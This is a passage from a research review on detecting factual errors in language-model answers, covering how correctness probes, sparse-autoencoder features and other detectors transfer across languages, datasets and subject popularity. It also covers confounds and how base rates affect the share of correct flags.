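*Grad Detect* did about as well on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, as on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.80–0.86. This is encouraging for rare facts, because a detector that flagged them all as errors would have trouble with a test made up largely of them. But PopQA's subjects vary in popularity, so a classifier could gain a good deal by flagging the most obscure ones. Separate results for subjects of similar popularity would show whether *Grad Detect* can recognise the rare facts a model has learned correctly.

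## Error detectors on unfamiliar subjects and languages

Like *Grad Detect*, a correctness probe learns from labelled answers, but it uses activations instead of gradients to predict whether an answer is right. It does not require a theory of why answers go wrong. Someone who only wants to catch errors has little reason to measure breadth unless the measurement beats such a probe or helps where the probe fails.

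### Predicting correctness from the first token

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers for six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and MMLU. A random forest (many decision trees that vote) used the activations at the first output token to predict whether each answer would be correct, and it was right about 75% of the time.

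That figure overstates the classifiers' skill, because always guessing the more common outcome is right 63% of the time on average. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, such guessing was right 73.5% of the time and the classifier 78.5%. The classifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.58 to 0.74 on MMLU.

Classifiers that used the logit lens to measure the model's certainty at each layer did better on TriviaQA, at 0.75 to 0.85. The most useful measurements came from the final layer and reflect the model's ordinary confidence. But classifiers that left out the final layer did better than classifiers that used only the final layer, so the earlier layers contain information that the final confidence doesn't.

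Liu, Jain and colleagues also tested a score that measures how much the MLP layers change the model's predicted token. It reached 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only about 0.55 on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. A signal that works for one kind of question may be almost useless for another, even in the same model.

### Between English and Arabic

In each of these tests, the training and test questions came from the same collection. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) changed the language, the collection or both between training and testing. It used 772 English questions from TruthfulQA, their Arabic translations, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. The six models have up to 14 billion parameters, and all handle both languages.

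For each answer, the researchers measured how much the activations changed from layer to layer, how much the attention patterns changed, and how the token probabilities varied. They then trained a small neural network on about 600 labelled answers to predict errors from these measurements. The table shows its AUROC, averaged over the six models.

| Trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
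|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Changing only the language lowered the detectors' scores by 0.12 on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA and 0.13 on the English one. The scores fell even though the researchers rescaled the measurements separately for each language to keep the generally lower token probabilities of Arabic answers from distorting the results. In everyday use, this correction would require a sample of answers in the new language.

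The averages combine very different results for individual models. With SILMA, an Arabic-optimised model, a detector trained in English had an AUROC of 0.43 on Arabic, and one trained in Arabic had 0.44 on English, both slightly worse than guessing. With Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English did as well on Arabic as one trained in Arabic. For four of the six models, training on Arabic TruthfulQA gave better results on HalluScore than training on HalluScore itself.

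However, the HalluScore results may be very noisy. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 score of 97.77% there in every run, which is what it would get by flagging all 206 test answers as wrong if 197 of them were. The AUROC would then depend on only nine correct answers.

These models probably saw far more English than Arabic in training, yet detectors trained and tested on Arabic TruthfulQA did slightly better than the English ones. So having less training text in a language doesn't by itself prevent error detection, at least in models built to support that language. The detectors did worse when their labelled examples came from a different source than the test questions.

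### From familiar to new questions

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, tried to make a detector more robust by using features from a sparse autoencoder. They first located the layers of Gemma 2 9B where right and wrong answers diverge most sharply, layers 23 to 35 of 42. In those layers, they scored each feature by how strongly it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

push towards the error = s × w · (u_wrong − u_right)

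Here, s is the feature's activation, w is the direction it adds to the model's activations, and the two u vectors are the directions that raise the scores of the wrong and right tokens. They kept the 100 features with the strongest push and trained a simple classifier on them, using questions from HaluEval, a collection of right and wrong answers. They tested it on other HaluEval questions and on 4,000 answers to TriviaQA questions, half of them wrong.

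| Method | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope, using activations from six layers | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA, using activations from one layer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.72 |

On new data, HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope shrank from 0.085 to 0.015, and SAPLMA fell below semantic entropy, which needs no labelled examples. Semantic entropy did better on TriviaQA than on HaluEval, so the other three methods' lower scores on TriviaQA don't simply mean that errors there are harder to detect. The paper gives its own method a TriviaQA score of 0.84 in one appendix comparison but 0.80 in every other comparison.

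Detectors perform worse when the subject changes more. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained classifiers to detect hallucinations from neuron activity in five models, covering general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.78 when classifiers were tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.56 when they were tested on a different one. The change of subject may not explain the whole drop, because the tasks also differed in form. For example, the legal task was to identify the right holding in a case, while the financial task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence.

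Detectors can also do poorly on tasks similar to those they were trained on. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that check whether a text is faithful to its source. After training on one collection, they scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from another, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though the training collection included summaries. Training on more collections may not solve the problem. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), it did little to improve detectors based on attention, and none exceeded 0.53 on questions about company finances.

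More encouragingly, the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained to flag invented names, dates and references also did well at detecting wrong answers to mathematics problems.

### What a probe may learn instead

A probe can predict errors well without measuring correctness. If a model gets most history questions right and most chemistry questions wrong, a probe can do well by recognising chemistry questions. It then can't help decide which chemistry answers to trust, and it may mislead on another subject.

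Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a geometric explanation for failures of this kind. They had three models read prepared right and wrong answers, and computed the direction

δ = (average activations for wrong answers) − (average activations for right answers)

Linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.95 within each of three datasets. When the researchers removed δ from the activations, detection fell to chance. But δ pointed in almost unrelated directions in different datasets.

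Suppose an answer's activations consist of two numbers. In geography, wrong answers are 2 higher than right answers on the first number and no different on the second. In history, wrong answers are 2 higher on the second number only. A probe that learned δ from geography ignores the second number, so it does no better than chance on history, even though the activations separate right and wrong answers equally well in both subjects.

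Some of HalluSAE's features also look specific to their training questions. One was most active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993. Such a feature could help on HaluEval, where half the errors were numerical, but would help little on questions about people.

An error detector may only be tracking how popular a subject is, which is a particular concern for sparsely covered questions. Cheang and colleagues tried to detect errors using only the subject's Wikipedia page views. On errors that didn't draw on anything the model had learned about the subject, this reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. A probe that tracked only popularity could therefore score well on these errors, though this doesn't show that the best probe relies on popularity. On errors that came from real associations, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, page views did no better than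 chance (0.48).

The activations may also contain less information about truth when the wording is unfamiliar. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typos, using unusual word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They retrained their probes on each altered version, so the probes didn't have to transfer from the original wording. Detection still got worse, and translation worsened it more than its effect on perplexity would suggest.

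This conflicts somewhat with the good results for Arabic in *CrossHallu*, but the tasks differed. Haller and colleagues tested prepared statements, while Alansari and colleagues tested the models' own answers and included their token probabilities. Coverage of a topic did not explain how well its probes withstood the changes. Detection declined sharply for US history, whose wording was familiar to the model, but much less for electrical engineering, whose wording was less familiar.

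### Matching questions on frequency

Transfer tests between whole datasets can show that a detector fails but not why, because the subject, format and popularity all change at once. Researchers could test whether a probe detects errors or only obscurity by comparing right and wrong answers to questions that the training data covers equally well.

Researchers could use a model whose training data is public and pair each wrong answer with a right answer to the same type of question about an equally rare subject. For example, they might pair a wrong birthday for a surveyor with a right birthday for an engineer, each named on three pages of that data. On such pairs, a probe that has learned only to recognise obscure names would have an AUROC of 0.5.

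Besides matching the subjects, researchers should match how often each subject appears together with its correct answer, because *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that accuracy depends most closely on that count. They might also need to match the popularity of the model's answers. In that study, between 40% and 70% of the wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, so a probe could learn to treat famous names as a sign of error.

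A stricter control is to sample several answers to one question and compare the right ones with the wrong ones, since they share a subject, format and difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to a simple estimate of difficulty in comparisons across different questions, but still helped to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This control can't be used for confident errors, however, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

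When matching would leave too few examples, researchers can remove the influence of a confounding factor statistically. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether a model's program would work, with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so the researchers fitted a straight line between prompt length and each activation, and trained another probe on what was left. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) similarly corrects the probe's final score for the problem's difficulty and source, the length of the reasoning and the answer, and whether the answer is a number. Such corrections remove only the relationships they model, so a straight-line fit can leave some of length's influence.

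### How many warnings are right

Even a detector that transfers perfectly can become more or less useful when the subject changes. Suppose it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If a share e of all answers are wrong, the share of its flags that are right is

0.8e / (0.8e + 0.2(1 − e))

| Errors among 1,000 answers | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
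|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 195 | 9% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 400 | 320 | 120 | 73% |
| 930 | 744 | 14 | 98% |

With 100 errors, 80 of the 260 flags are right, so most are false alarms. With 400 errors, 320 of the 440 flags are right, although the detector hasn't improved and its AUROC is the same. The answers it doesn't flag are less reliable, since 80 of 560 are wrong (14%), compared with 20 of 740 (3%) when there were 100 errors.

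The first and last rows use real error rates. In *HalluScan* (2026), models got 2.5% of commonsense questions wrong and 93% of scientific ones. Cut-offs chosen on subjects with many errors gave an F1 of only 0.06 on the commonsense questions, mainly because there were so few errors to find.

The example assumes that the detector always catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers, but these rates may well change on sparsely covered subjects. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 52% of questions about the most popular subjects and 5% of those about the least popular. Nearly all the errors about unpopular subjects were of the kind that probes detect easily, so the detector might catch more than 80% of them. It might also flag more correct answers if it has partly learned to recognise obscure subjects. If it caught 90% of errors but flagged half the correct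 answers, then with 400 errors in 1,000 answers, only 360 of the 660 answers it flagged would be wrong, or 55% instead of 73%.

So a developer would need to measure both rates on labelled answers about the subjects in question, including enough correct answers to estimate the false-alarm rate. Correct answers are hard to collect where the model is nearly always wrong. For the least popular subjects in the study by Cheang and colleagues, only about 50 of every 1,000 answers would be correct.

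### Adding breadth to a probe

No study appears to have shown that adding a measure of breadth to a correctness probe catches more errors. The closest work combines other signals. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues didn't use a probe, and the counts they added to the model's log-probability measure coverage, not breadth. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) did use probes, but they chose which tokens' activations to include by the model's uncertainty about each token, which isn't a measure of breadth either. Their method detected unreliable answers better than uncertainty alone.

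One reason to still try the combination is that probes on a model's internal states miss some confident errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes such errors, which arise when a model relies on a common association, such as the one between a surname and a nationality. A surname doesn't determine a person's nationality, so evidence that the answer came from a pattern covering thousands of surnames would be a reason to doubt it, even if the model was confident.

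A fair test would train one probe on activations alone and another on activations plus a breadth measure, then compare them on new subjects with matched frequencies. The breadth measure might not help if the activations already contain the same information. For example, a probe can already use the features for known and unknown names, so another signal of familiarity might add nothing. Gradient-based scores and Goodfire's curvature estimates are more likely to help because they also depend on the model's weights, which aren't part of the probe's input.
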